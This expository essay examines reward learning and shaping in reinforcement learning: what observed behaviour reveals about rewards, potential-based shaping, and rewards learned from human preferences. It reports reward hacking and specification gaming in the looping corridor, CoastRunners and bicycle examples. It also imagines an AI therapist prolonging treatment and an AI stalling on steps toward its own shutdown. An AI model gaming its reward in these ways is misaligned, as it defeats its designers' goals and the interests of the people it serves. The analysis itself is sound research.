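An observer who knows the corridor's layout and watches one of the agents forever can't tell which agent it is if it behaves optimally. Mistakes can show how much an agent minds different errors, but they don't distinguish these agents if each chooses actions with probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's advantage. Shaping doesn't change advantages, so it doesn't change how often the agents make each mistake. When β is 10, both agents step forward from the start 71% of the time and from the door 87% of the time.

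Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains hidden with unlimited data of various kinds. Leaving aside rewards for steps that are impossible or that the agent can never reach, their main results are:

| What the observer has | Changes to reward that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Optimal Q-values | Moving reward among an action's possible next states without changing its average |
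| Noisy choices of actions | The same, and any potential-based shaping |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that keeps those actions optimal and the others not |
| Exact returns of whole runs | Shaping with a potential of 0 at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with an equal potential at every starting state |
| Choices between gambles over whole runs | The same, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
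| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | None |

If every run begins at the start, the exact return of a full run distinguishes the original agent from the one shaped with V*. When both walk straight to the food, the original agent gets 0.9 and the shaped agent gets 0. But the exact return doesn't distinguish the original agent from the one with the safe version of the door bonus. That agent gets 0.1 on its first step and 0.889 on its second, so its return is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.889, which is also 0.9.

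Comparing parts of runs reveals more because the potentials no longer cancel. An observer could ask each agent to choose between waiting once at the start and doing nothing. With β at 10, the original agent would choose waiting half the time, because both options give a reward of 0, while the shaped agent would choose it 29% of the time. This test works only if the agent counts the reward within each option and ignores where it ends up afterward.

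The noise in these comparisons is useful because how often an agent picks the worse option shows how large the difference is. A perfectly consistent agent shows only which option it prefers. Skalse and colleagues prove that in some environments, perfectly consistent comparisons of parts of runs are not enough to find an optimal policy. They also find that most of the other kinds of data are enough, as long as the environment stays the same. An engineer who only wants to reproduce good behavior can therefore often ignore the ambiguity.

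Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the ambiguity with a formula. They study agents that trade off reward against keeping their choices random, with a number λ setting the weight on randomness. Take any policy π that gives every action some chance, and any function v of the states. Then π is the optimal policy, and v is its value function, for exactly one reward function:

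f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

T is the transition rule. The observer can see π and T but is free to choose v. The corridor has four unknown rewards, one for each action at the start and the door, but the policy gives only two numbers, the chance of going forward from each place. The two unknowns left over are the values of the start and the door.

An observer who sets v to 0 everywhere gets f = λ log π, which describes an agent with no interest in the future. Any steady pursuit of a distant goal could therefore come from immediately liking each step toward it. Cao and colleagues note that many methods for inferring reward from behavior implicitly make this assumption.

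### Changing the discount or the corridor

The agents behave differently if γ drops to 0 and both relearn, so that each maximizes only its next reward. At the start, the original agent gets 0 whether it stays or steps forward, so it is indifferent. The shaped agent gets −0.09 for staying and 0 for stepping forward, so it still advances. Similarly, if Alice stopped caring about her future, she would still eat vegetables for their taste but not for her health.

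The test also distinguishes Wiewiora's two learners. The optimist gets the ordinary reward, so it becomes indifferent in the start state once γ is 0 and it has had enough experience, while the shaped learner keeps advancing.

However, the shaping rewards must keep the values they had when γ was 0.9. If a designer recomputed them with γ at 0, every action in state s would receive a shaping reward of −Φ(s). Staying and stepping forward would both earn −0.9, so the shaped agent would be indifferent between them too. The test therefore reveals a difference only if the agent's rewards are set independently of its discount factor.

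Changing the corridor's layout may distinguish the original agent from the shaped one, depending on what the rewards are attached to. If the controls at the start are swapped, so that "stay" moves the agent to the door and "forward" leaves it in place, the original agent learns to choose "stay" and then eats. If the shaped agent's rewards belong to transitions, moving from the start to the door still gives a reward of 0 under either control, and remaining at the start still gives −0.09, so the shaped agent also learns the new controls and eats. With rewards attached this way, no change in layout can distinguish the two agents, because Ng and colleagues' theorem holds for every transition rule.

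Now suppose the shaped agent's rewards depend only on its place and action. At the start, choosing "forward" gives a reward of 0 and choosing "stay" gives −0.09, whatever happens next. This agent chooses "forward" forever and never leaves the start. Its reward was equivalent to the original only in the corridor for which the designer computed it.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for rewards of this second sort. Suppose two agents have the same reward function but different discounts or transition rules. An observer who sees both agents' optimal behavior can recover the reward up to a constant, provided the differences are large enough that the two settings do not allow the same reward to be split into two different sets of values. The proof assumes the observer knows that the reward function is the same in both settings.

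Skalse and colleagues give a more pessimistic result for rewards on transitions. Suppose the last step in the corridor succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as the reverse, so both schemes give the same Q-values. If the step then becomes reliable, the first scheme gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. An observer who knew only the Q-values from the old corridor could not have predicted which reward the step would now give. More generally, wherever the transition probabilities change, such an observer can't put any limit on the average reward in the new environment.

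### Spoiling the food for both agents

Devaluation exposed differences between planners and agents with cached values, so it might seem a natural way to find out whether the shaped agent wants the food. The trouble is deciding what it would be to devalue the food for an agent that gets a total of 0 for eating it. There are at least three options for a planner that knows its new rewards:

| Change to the shaped agent | Reward for eating | What it does |
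|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1 from the reward for eating | −1 | Becomes indifferent everywhere |
| Set the reward for eating to 0 | 0, as before | Keeps going to the food |
| Remove the food's reward and recompute the potentials | 0, with every other reward also 0 | Becomes indifferent everywhere |

Subtracting 1 most closely matches the change to the original agent, whose reward for eating falls from 1 to 0. The theorem guarantees that the shaped agent will then respond in the same way. At the start, it can stay forever with a reward of −0.09 a step, or it can go to the door and eat. Both options have a discounted total of −0.9. Adams and Dickinson's treatment seems closest to this version, since illness changed what the pellets were worth to the rats and left the rest of the training situation unchanged.

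But to subtract the right amount, someone has to know that the 0 for eating is made up of 1 for food and −1 for leaving the door. An agent that stores the two parts separately contains that information. If it stores only the total, it has no record of the 1 that should be removed, and setting the reward for eating to 0 changes nothing because it is already 0.

When both agents become indifferent, they do so for different reasons. The original agent no longer expects anything from the food. The shaped agent still gets a better immediate reward for stepping forward from the start, but it expects a penalty for being at the door. Setting γ to 0 after the food spoils makes the difference visible. The original agent is indifferent at both the start and the door. The shaped agent steps forward from the start to avoid losing 0.09, then turns back at the door because it would lose 1 by eating and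 only 0.19 by turning back. It goes back and forth, much like the agent with the simple door bonus after the food was gone.

### Whether the agents have the same ends

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) offer a way to say that the two agents have the same ends. They compare a reward function to a sentence. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but describe the same event. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. On their account, a reward function means a preference ordering over policies, and potential-based shaping changes the form of a goal but not its meaning.

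Skalse and colleagues' result about gambles supports this. Economists usually treat two utility functions as equivalent if one is the other multiplied by a positive number plus a constant, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. For returns from whole runs, changes of that kind correspond exactly to rescaling the reward and adding a potential that is equal at all starting states. In the corridor, every run from the start scores 0.9 lower for the shaped agent than for the original, so the two agents' returns are equivalent in this sense.

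The tests with γ seem to count against Abel and Ho, because agents with the same ends should not start behaving differently from each other when they become impatient. They can reply that a reward function expresses a preference only when paired with a rule for combining rewards over time, and that the discount is part of that rule. Two reward functions that express the same preferences under one discount may therefore express different preferences under another. This is a fair defense of the claim that the agents share a goal now, but it doesn't show that they would go on sharing one.

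Some of Abel and Ho's examples are equally fragile. Abel and Ho describe eating out less and cooking at home more as similar goals with different forms, and suggest that the second is easier to plan for. But someone who starts skipping dinner achieves only the first. Whether two goals are equivalent depends on the options available, and people usually distinguish ends partly by what someone would do if the options changed.

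Their account also concerns goals, which they distinguish from desires. Extending it to final desires would preserve the idea that both agents have the same ends, but we would have to give up the reward–desire mapping. If reward is only notation, we cannot infer which agent wants food for its own sake from the fact that one gets 1 for eating and the other gets 0. The agents share a preference for runs that reach the food sooner, but that preference does not determine which parts of a run are ends and which are means.

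The alternative is that their ends differ because their internal workings do. The original agent has to predict food to prefer the door, while the shaped agent needs only its next reward. This difference is more than a choice of words, because it has consequences in the tests with impatience and swapped controls. Similarly, someone who trains to run a marathon and someone who simply hates to see their times get worse might follow the same schedule for years, but only the first would lose their reason to train if the race were canceled.

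This view fits the mapping better, but it describes the agent oddly. On this view, the shaped agent has no interest in food, but after a constant shift in its potentials it wants food and enjoys waiting. If its rewards belong to transitions, the shift doesn't change what it would do in any corridor with the same discount. It is hard to believe that an agent acquires a taste for waiting when a designer subtracts 1 from two numbers. The difference in structure seems real, but it doesn't support a list of final ends as detailed as one read directly from the reward on each step.

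Perhaps, then, there is no fact about what either agent finally wants. Jenner and colleagues provide some support for this by comparing shaping to a "gauge transformation" in physics, which changes the mathematical description but nothing measurable. They also give a rule for selecting one standard reward function from each family related by shaping. The rule makes reward functions easier to compare, but it is only a convention, so it doesn't show that the agent's ends are the things the selected function rewards.

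The comparison with physics holds only if nothing measurable changes, but something does change for agents that keep using their rewards. An impatient shaped agent advances, while an impatient original agent is indifferent to advancing. There is therefore a fact about how their preferences depend on the future, even if it doesn't give a complete list of their ends.

Suppose instead that learning has stopped and both agents keep only their tables of stored values. For the two actions at the start, one table has 0.9 and 0.81, and the other has 0 and −0.09. Neither agent still receives reward or uses γ to choose, so spoiling the food or changing the discount has no effect on what they do. Both choose by the same gap of 0.09. Different rewards trained the two tables, but no remaining process in either agent depends on that difference.

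## Shaping rewards that replace the intended goal

Engineers used shaping rewards before anyone had proved which ones were safe, and some discovered unsafe ones only by watching how their agents behaved. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal a kilometer away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

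A rider circling with a radius of 50 meters gets about 100 meters closer to a distant goal during half of each lap and loses the same distance during the other half. If every meter gained earned the same reward and meters lost were not penalized, ten laps would earn as much, before discounting, as riding all the way to a goal about 1,000 meters away, and an eleventh lap would earn more.

Ng and colleagues report that David Andre and Astro Teller had a similar failure with a soccer-playing agent. Touching the ball is useful in soccer, so the agent got a reward for it. It learned to go up to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as it could. Ng and colleagues trace such bugs to bonuses that are not differences in potential.

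### One more lap

The corridor is small enough to calculate exactly when this happens. Suppose a designer adds 0.5 for every arrival at the door and charges nothing for stepping back. An agent that goes back and forth forever gets the bonus on every second step:

0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + 0.9⁴ × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63

Fetching the food returns only 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

The agent can end up in an endless loop by comparing only two options, eating now and eating after one more lap. At the door, eating immediately is worth 1, and going back for one more lap and then eating is worth 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, so the agent does another lap. When it returns to the door, it faces the same choice with the same values and puts off eating again.

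For a bonus b and a food reward R, the loop wins when

b / (1 − γ²) > b + γR, or b > R(1 − γ²) / γ

With R at 1 and γ at 0.9, the threshold is about 0.21, so in this corridor a bonus of 0.22 diverts the agent from the food but a bonus of 0.2 does not. The threshold is 1.5 when γ is 0.5 and 0.02 when γ is 0.99. The more weight an agent gives future reward, the smaller the bonus that can divert it.

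Without discounting, an agent that can endlessly repeat a loop with a positive total reward can collect more than any finite goal reward. In an example from Klassen's presentation of Ng and colleagues' paper, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then give 2 − 1 = 1 in total, and the agent can repeat the pair indefinitely. The designer can fix this by giving each place a potential 3 higher than the one before and adding the change in potential to the reward for each step. A step back then gives −4 instead of −1, so the pair totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

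The same repair works in the corridor, as it did for the earlier bonus of 0.1. If the door has a potential of 0.556, arriving there still brings 0.5, but a lap from the start nets 0, and the return for fetching the food is 0.9 again.

Intermediate rewards can also stop an agent partway. In 2017 Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack one brick on another. In one version, the arm got 0.125 for being close to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for completing the stack. While they were designing such rewards, one agent would not stack the bricks because it would lose the grasping reward before it got the stacking reward. Stacking may still have been the best policy, but the agent had to accept that loss first. Another agent, rewarded for raising the bottom face of a brick, knocked the brick over so that its bottom face was briefly higher.

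### A boat race without a finish

The best-known case involved no added bonus. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing and used it as the reward.

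The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

Among people trying to win the race, hitting targets and getting around the course are presumably correlated. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) bases its definition on the breakdown of this kind of correlation. A substitute for the true objective works within some range of behavior, but an agent that pursues it outside that range does worse at the true objective. The corridor's bonus also fits this definition, because arriving at the door perfectly predicts eating for agents that only walk forward, until an agent learns to turn around.

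The boat and corridor agents differ in whether they are rewarded for reaching the intended goal, which matters for what they want. The looping corridor agent still gets 1 for eating, the largest reward available on any single step, so it would eat if a latch on the door stopped it from going back. The boat agent got no reward for finishing the race itself. Closing off the lagoon would only have made it look for targets elsewhere, and it would have finished only if following them took it to the finish.

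### What the looping agent wants

One might say that the looping agent treats a means as an end. The designer rewarded the agent for reaching the door because it is on the way to the food, but the agent now pursues the door and neglects the food. People describe a miser the same way, as someone who first wanted money for what it could buy and later came to want it for itself.

But the miser once had a desire that made money worth having, while the corridor agent may have no such history. If the bonus was there from the first run, the agent received 0.5 at the door before it ever reached the food. The agent also hasn't miscalculated, since looping does return 2.63. On this second description, the door served the food only in the designer's plan. It was never merely a means for the agent, because the agent's reward function made it an end.

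DeepMind (2020) uses the term "specification gaming" for meeting the letter of an objective without achieving its intended outcome, and gives a human example. A student rewarded for good homework copies another student's answers and learns nothing. The teacher rewards homework as a means to learning, but it would be odd to say the student mistook this means for an end, because the student may never have cared about learning. The comparison with the corridor agent is imperfect, since the student probably wants good marks for some further reason, while the agent gets its reward at the door and needs no further reason to go there.

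The second description seems better to me for an agent trained with the bonus from the beginning. The first has a stronger case if the agent learned the corridor with food alone and the designer added the bonus later. The door's value of 1 then came entirely from the food before the door acquired a reward of its own. Even so, the change came from outside the agent. Rigoli proposed that, in rats, a cue's learned value could itself become part of the reward function, which would match the miser more closely.

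A mismatch between the designer's ends and the agent's need not be a mistake. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* treats choosing the agent's reward function as a separate problem, in which the designer looks for the reward that leads the agent to do best by the designer's own goals. That reward may differ from the designer's, as it did for Singh and colleagues' simulated learners, which ate more because opening boxes was an end for them. The bicycle agent's reward also differed from its designers' goal, but the agent could collect it without getting closer to the destination they intended.

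The reward–desire mapping gives the right predictions in these cases. It implies that the corridor agent has two final ends, the door and the food, and that it pursues the door because it can reach the door repeatedly. If the food spoils, the agent goes on looping, and its return is still 2.63. An agent that wanted the door only as a means to the food would lose interest in the door. If the designer removes the bonus and the agent relearns, it goes to the food. Abel and Ho's account, on which a goal is an ordering of policies, also implies that the bonus has changed the agent's goal, because looping now ranks above eating.

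It is still risky to infer an agent's ends from its reward on single steps. The agent with the potential also gets 0.5 for arriving at the door, and it doesn't loop. An observer has to add up the rewards over a whole lap to see the difference. The loop also doesn't settle whether an agent that exploits its reward function wants the door or the reward.

### Adding guidance without changing the optimum

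Designers still need extra rewards for hard tasks such as the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers often use Random Network Distillation there, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. An agent can also get stuck collecting this curiosity bonus. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem known as "dancing with skulls", in which the agent tends to seek out risky behavior. In a related problem, an agent lingers near a source of unpredictable events, such as a television showing noise, and neglects the task.

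Several recent methods take an arbitrary bonus and try to make it safe. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) gradually fades the bonus to zero during training. Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM) lets the agent collect bonuses throughout a run and takes them all back on the last step. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) includes PBIM as a special case but can also take each bonus back after a fixed delay of D steps:

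F′_t = F_t − γ^(−D) F_(t−D)

Here F is the original bonus. Dividing by γ^D makes the deduction larger to make up for the delay. Forbes and colleagues tested all three in Montezuma's Revenge, and none outperformed an agent trained with the curiosity bonus alone.

They therefore propose a fourth method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS). It keeps separate estimates of the future task reward and the future bonus, and changes the bonus only where it would otherwise alter which action is best. In the corridor, turning back at the door is worth 0.81 in food reward and eating is worth 1, so turning back is worse by 0.19. But it gives the agent a chance to collect the next bonus, worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The bonus therefore tips the choice by 0.26, and ADOPS charges slightly more than that for turning back. It leaves the other rewards alone. For a bonus of 0.5 at the door, the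 four methods work out as follows:

| Method | Change to the rewards | Result in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| PIES | The bonus fades to 0 | Looping stops being best when the bonus falls below 0.21 |
| GRM, delay of one step | −0.556 on the step after each arrival | The same rewards as with a potential of 0.556 at the door |
| PBIM | All bonuses taken back on the last step | An agent that eats after ten arrivals loses 17.1 at the end |
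| ADOPS | Just over −0.26 for turning back | Looping returns slightly less than 1.4, and eating returns 1.4 |

Long runs seem to be difficult for PBIM because the deduction comes so late. In the PBIM row, ten arrivals bring only 5 in bonuses, but a deduction that late has to be more than three times as large to cancel them. The agent then has to work out which of its many earlier steps led to the penalty. The weakness of PIES is that an agent that has spent most of its training on the loop needs enough time after the bonus has faded to learn about the food.

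Forbes and colleagues report that ADOPS improved on the curiosity bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge. They also prove that it allows safe bonuses that no potential can reproduce. The corridor example includes such a bonus, since each lap under ADOPS still earns a little, but never enough to make laps more rewarding than eating. However, the exact adjustment depends on the optimal values, which the agent has not yet learned, so in practice ADOPS uses the agent's current estimates.

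The repairs also leave agents with different ends, at least by the mapping's standard. If the food's reward drops to 0 and every other number in the table stays fixed, all courses of action become equally good with the potential, but with ADOPS the agent goes back to looping because the door still brings a net reward. Both methods guaranteed only that the agent would fetch the food while it was worth fetching.

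Another approach is to have a second AI system supply the potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026), a small model that can interpret images looks at pairs of pictures from the task and judges which is closer to a goal described in words. A network learns a score r(s) from these judgments, and the potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s))

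where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. Final states get a potential of 0. The goal reward is 1, so the last step into the goal always brings at least 0.1.

Using the score as a potential makes its errors much less dangerous. Suppose the network wrongly rates the start at 0.8 and the door at 0.2. If the agent received these numbers directly as rewards on arrival, staying at the start forever would return 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, while fetching the food would return 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. If they are potentials, staying forever returns −0.8 and fetching the food returns 0.1. An untrained agent will still be slow to discover the route, because the first step forward brings −0.62 while staying brings only −0.08. Müller and Kudenko accept this drawback in exchange for cheaper models, and report faster learning on simulated robot tasks even with inaccurate judgments.

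The benefit of potential-based shaping isn't always large. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in learning speed, although the potentials were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them. Claims that a method preserves the optimal policy can also be wrong. Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any bonus into a potential-based form, but in 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy.

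None of these methods would have helped the boat. They preserve whichever behavior earns the most under the original reward, and circling the lagoon already scored higher than finishing the race. Laidlaw's remedy is to let an agent pursue the imperfect reward only while it stays close to some reference behavior, such as how people play a racing game. This requires good behavior to copy, and it may hold back an agent that has found a better way to race. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or from people's evaluations of the agent's runs, and thought very little feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. The reward would then depend on what people approve of, but people also approve of things that are only means, and a program can mistake these for ends.

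## Rewards learned from human choices

People can often recognize good behavior that they couldn't describe as a reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this ability to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. They watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time.

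The comparisons train a reward predictor, r̂, which gives a number to each step. The method assumes that a person's choice depends on the total reward in each clip:

P(first clip chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(total₁ − total₂))

Each total is the sum of r̂ over one clip. If the totals are equal, the person picks each clip half the time. If the first total is higher by 1, the person picks the first clip 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. Training adjusts r̂ to make the person's choices as probable as possible, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on r̂. Both kinds of training run at the same time, so the person judges new clips as the agent's behavior changes. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so their rallies were very long.

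On a set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained from 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the tasks' actual rewards. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the predictor had learned to give positive rewards to any behavior usually followed by high reward. A program made these comparisons by adding up the actual reward in each clip, so the predictor could learn this even though no choice depended on what happened after the clips. People can add to the effect, as in the racing game Enduro, where raters tended to favor any progress toward passing another car, which helped the agent learn.

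The researchers told their raters to judge only what they saw in the clip. But a rater who sees one car closing in on another can easily guess what comes next, and the formula that models raters' choices doesn't account for that guess.

### Choices that look ahead

Suppose a rater compares two one-step clips of an agent in the corridor. In one, the agent steps from the start to the door, and in the other it stays at the start. Neither clip contains food, so a rater who counted only the reward in each clip would be indifferent. A rater who looked ahead would prefer the step to the door.

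If this rater judges each step by its reward plus the discounted value of the place it leads to, the judgments match the Q-values from the first table of the corridor. A predictor that scores each place on arrival then learns these numbers, give or take a constant:

| Arriving at | Actual reward | Predicted reward | Predicted reward minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| Door | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
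| Food | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent trained on the third column goes back and forth between the start and the door, for a return of 8.57. Fetching the food would return only 1.8, because it ends the run. An agent trained on the last column fetches the food, because all other steps have negative rewards. The rater's choices fit both columns equally well, because subtracting 1 from every step's reward changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount. The earlier result that noisy comparisons of parts of runs fully determine the reward requires clips of different lengths. Christiano and colleagues normalized their predicted rewards to average zero for this reason, and they also removed early endings from their tasks.

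The choice of constant isn't the whole problem, as Marklund and colleagues show in a setting where runs never end and adding a constant makes no difference. They assume that people judge a clip by its "bootstrapped return", which is the reward along the way plus the value of the state where the clip stops. Take two clips that begin in the same state s₀ and move one step, to s₁ or to s₁′. What drives the person's choice is

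r(s₀) + V*(s₁) − r(s₀) − V*(s₁′) = V*(s₁) − V*(s₁′)

The predictor assumes that only reward matters, so it explains the same choice by

r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₀) − r̂(s₁′) = r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′)

The predictor fits the choices exactly only if the difference in learned reward between two states matches the difference in V*. With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to link every state to every other, the learned reward must therefore equal V* plus a constant. It then represents everything the person wanted as a means as though the person wanted it for itself. When the person compares longer clips, the predictor learns a mixture of reward and value.

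An assistant that learned from Alice's choices would give vegetables a high reward. If she eats them only for her health and likes ice cream, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. It has no reason to do so if it has learned that she wants vegetables for their own sake.

### How little value it takes

Such a reward could be harmless or even useful, since it encourages an agent to go where people see good prospects. Marklund and colleagues test this with an example that has three states. The "common state" has a reward of 0, the "instrumental goal" has a reward of −1, and the "terminal goal" has a large reward, M. In the first two states, the agent can move on or stay. Moving on from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. Moving on from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state.

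Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. The agent needs 100 attempts on average to leave the common state, so a round trip takes 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. This is the best the agent can do, and the worst is to stop at the instrumental goal, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the learned reward is correct for the other two states but assigns the instrumental goal a reward of M/20 = 5. According to r̂, stopping there earns 5 per step, while a round trip earns about 1 per step. The agent stops there and actually earns −1 per step from then on. In this example, any learned reward above 0.99 for the instrumental goal has the same effect. The terminal goal's reward is about a hundred times larger, but the agent can visit it too rarely to make up the difference.

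Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ "conflates" reward and value if, for some positive c and any constant k,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k are there because rescaling or shifting the reward doesn't change which policies are best in this setting. V* here measures how much reward the agent can expect from a state beyond its long-run average. Setting it to 0 at the common state, and taking a β of 0.05, gives the following numbers:

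| State | r | V* | r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The instrumental goal is one step from the terminal goal and almost as valuable, so even a small share of V* turns its negative reward into a sizable positive one. Once β exceeds about 0.02, the agent stops at the instrumental goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small the degree of conflation, the agent ends up with the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε small enough. When r̂ comes from one-step comparisons, β is 1, and an M of just over 1.01 is enough in this example. When M is below 1, the round trip isn't worth making anyway.

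Adding the change in V* to the reward, instead of V* itself, would avoid this damage. An agent that stayed at the instrumental goal would still get −1 on every step, because its value would not change. On a round trip, it would gain 97.1 and then about 2, and lose 99 on its return to the common state. These changes add up to zero, as in potential-based shaping.

### Where the problem could arise

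The example is dangerous because it has two kinds of state. Some have high rewards, but the agent can't visit them often. Others have high value but below-average reward, and the agent can visit them without limit. In the corridor, the food is the first kind because reaching it ends the run, and the door is the second because it is always one step from the start.

In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. In a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The predicted reward was high while the agent climbed, which suggests that the predictor had learned the value of getting closer to the key. In Private Eye, another game in the experiment, the agent paced back and forth under a suspect's window. Marklund and colleagues think this was a different error, in which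 the predictor rewarded nearly catching the suspect.

They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. An AI therapist that learned its reward from comparisons of therapy transcripts might get a reward for each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Similarly, an AI that got a reward for steps toward shutting itself down could have a reason to keep taking those steps without finishing.

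These last two cases are hypothetical. The theorems cover only the three-state example, apart from the result that one-step comparisons recover V*, which holds more widely. Marklund and colleagues concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. The ladder example suggests that a looser form of conflation can have the same effect, but it involves only one agent in one game.

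### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The results so far depend on the assumption that people judge a clip by how good things look at the end of it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people also consider how good things looked at the beginning. They call the resulting measure regret:

regret = V*(first state) − [ total reward in the clip + V*(last state) ]

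Regret is 0 if every step was the best available, and it grows with each mistake. This form of regret applies when the outcomes of actions are certain. If two clips begin in the same state, the first term is the same for both, and the regret and bootstrapped-return models predict the same choice. Their predictions can differ when the clips begin in different states. A step from the start to the door and a step from the door to the food are both the best available, so a person who chooses by regret is indifferent between them, while a person who chooses by bootstrapped return prefers the second.

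Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding toward the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The second clip contains less reward because of the scrape, so the formula used by Christiano and colleagues favors the first. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

To study how people choose, the researchers taught participants a delivery game on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. In the final data set, 50 people made 1,812 choices between short clips. When the difference in reward between two clips was held fixed, people tended to prefer the clip that ended with the vehicle in a better position than it started in.

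The regret model also predicted the choices better overall, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the model that counts only reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave the choices people made a typical probability of 57%, and the reward-only model gave them 54%. The advantage is modest, and neither model explains most of the variation in what people prefer. Reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when the samples of choices were small, though both models did well with large samples.

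### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people choose by regret but a predictor assumes they count only reward, the predictor learns the optimal advantage, A* = Q* − V*, instead of the reward. This happens because a clip's regret is the negative sum of its steps' advantages, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Marklund and colleagues describe a different mistake.

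In the corridor, these advantages are the same as the rewards of the earlier agent shaped with V*, which goes straight to the food. So an agent can safely use exact advantages as its reward, but not V*, because only the advantages subtract the value of the place where the step began.

If the predictor scores actions as well as states, comparisons between clips that start in the same state can't determine on their own whether it learns Q*, A* or something in between. Adding any constant to its scores for all the actions in one state doesn't change how well it fits those comparisons. Comparing clips that start in different states narrows the possibilities, but only if people take the starting state into account.

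The choices also don't determine the constant. If the predictor adds 0.2 to every advantage in the corridor, staying at the start brings −0.09 + 0.2 = 0.11 per step, for a return of 1.1, while fetching the food returns 0.38, so the agent stays at the start and never eats. Knox and colleagues reduce this problem by letting clips continue after a run has ended, with a reward of 0 for each step on which nothing happens. A person who chooses by regret is indifferent between such a step and a perfect move, so the predictor learns to score the best moves close to 0 as well.

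They tested these ideas in 90 small grid worlds, with a program making choices by regret. One agent used the learned advantages as rewards, and another simply took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the result depended on loops as expected. The agent that treated advantages as rewards avoided ending the run if any loop had a positive total, and tried to end it if every loop had a negative total. Whether this helped or hurt depended on whether the task called for finishing. In the other two runs, both agents did nearly as well as possible. In a separate test, agents learned faster from the learned advantages than from the actual rewards.

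Advantages can also mislead an agent when the world changes, as the swapped controls in the corridor showed. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox considers a grid where moving toward the goal carries no penalty and any other move carries a penalty of 1. If someone moved the goal, the agent would keep heading for the old location. Likewise, if Alice stopped believing that vegetables were good for her, an assistant rewarded for serving them would keep doing so until it learned from new choices she made.

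### Changing how people choose

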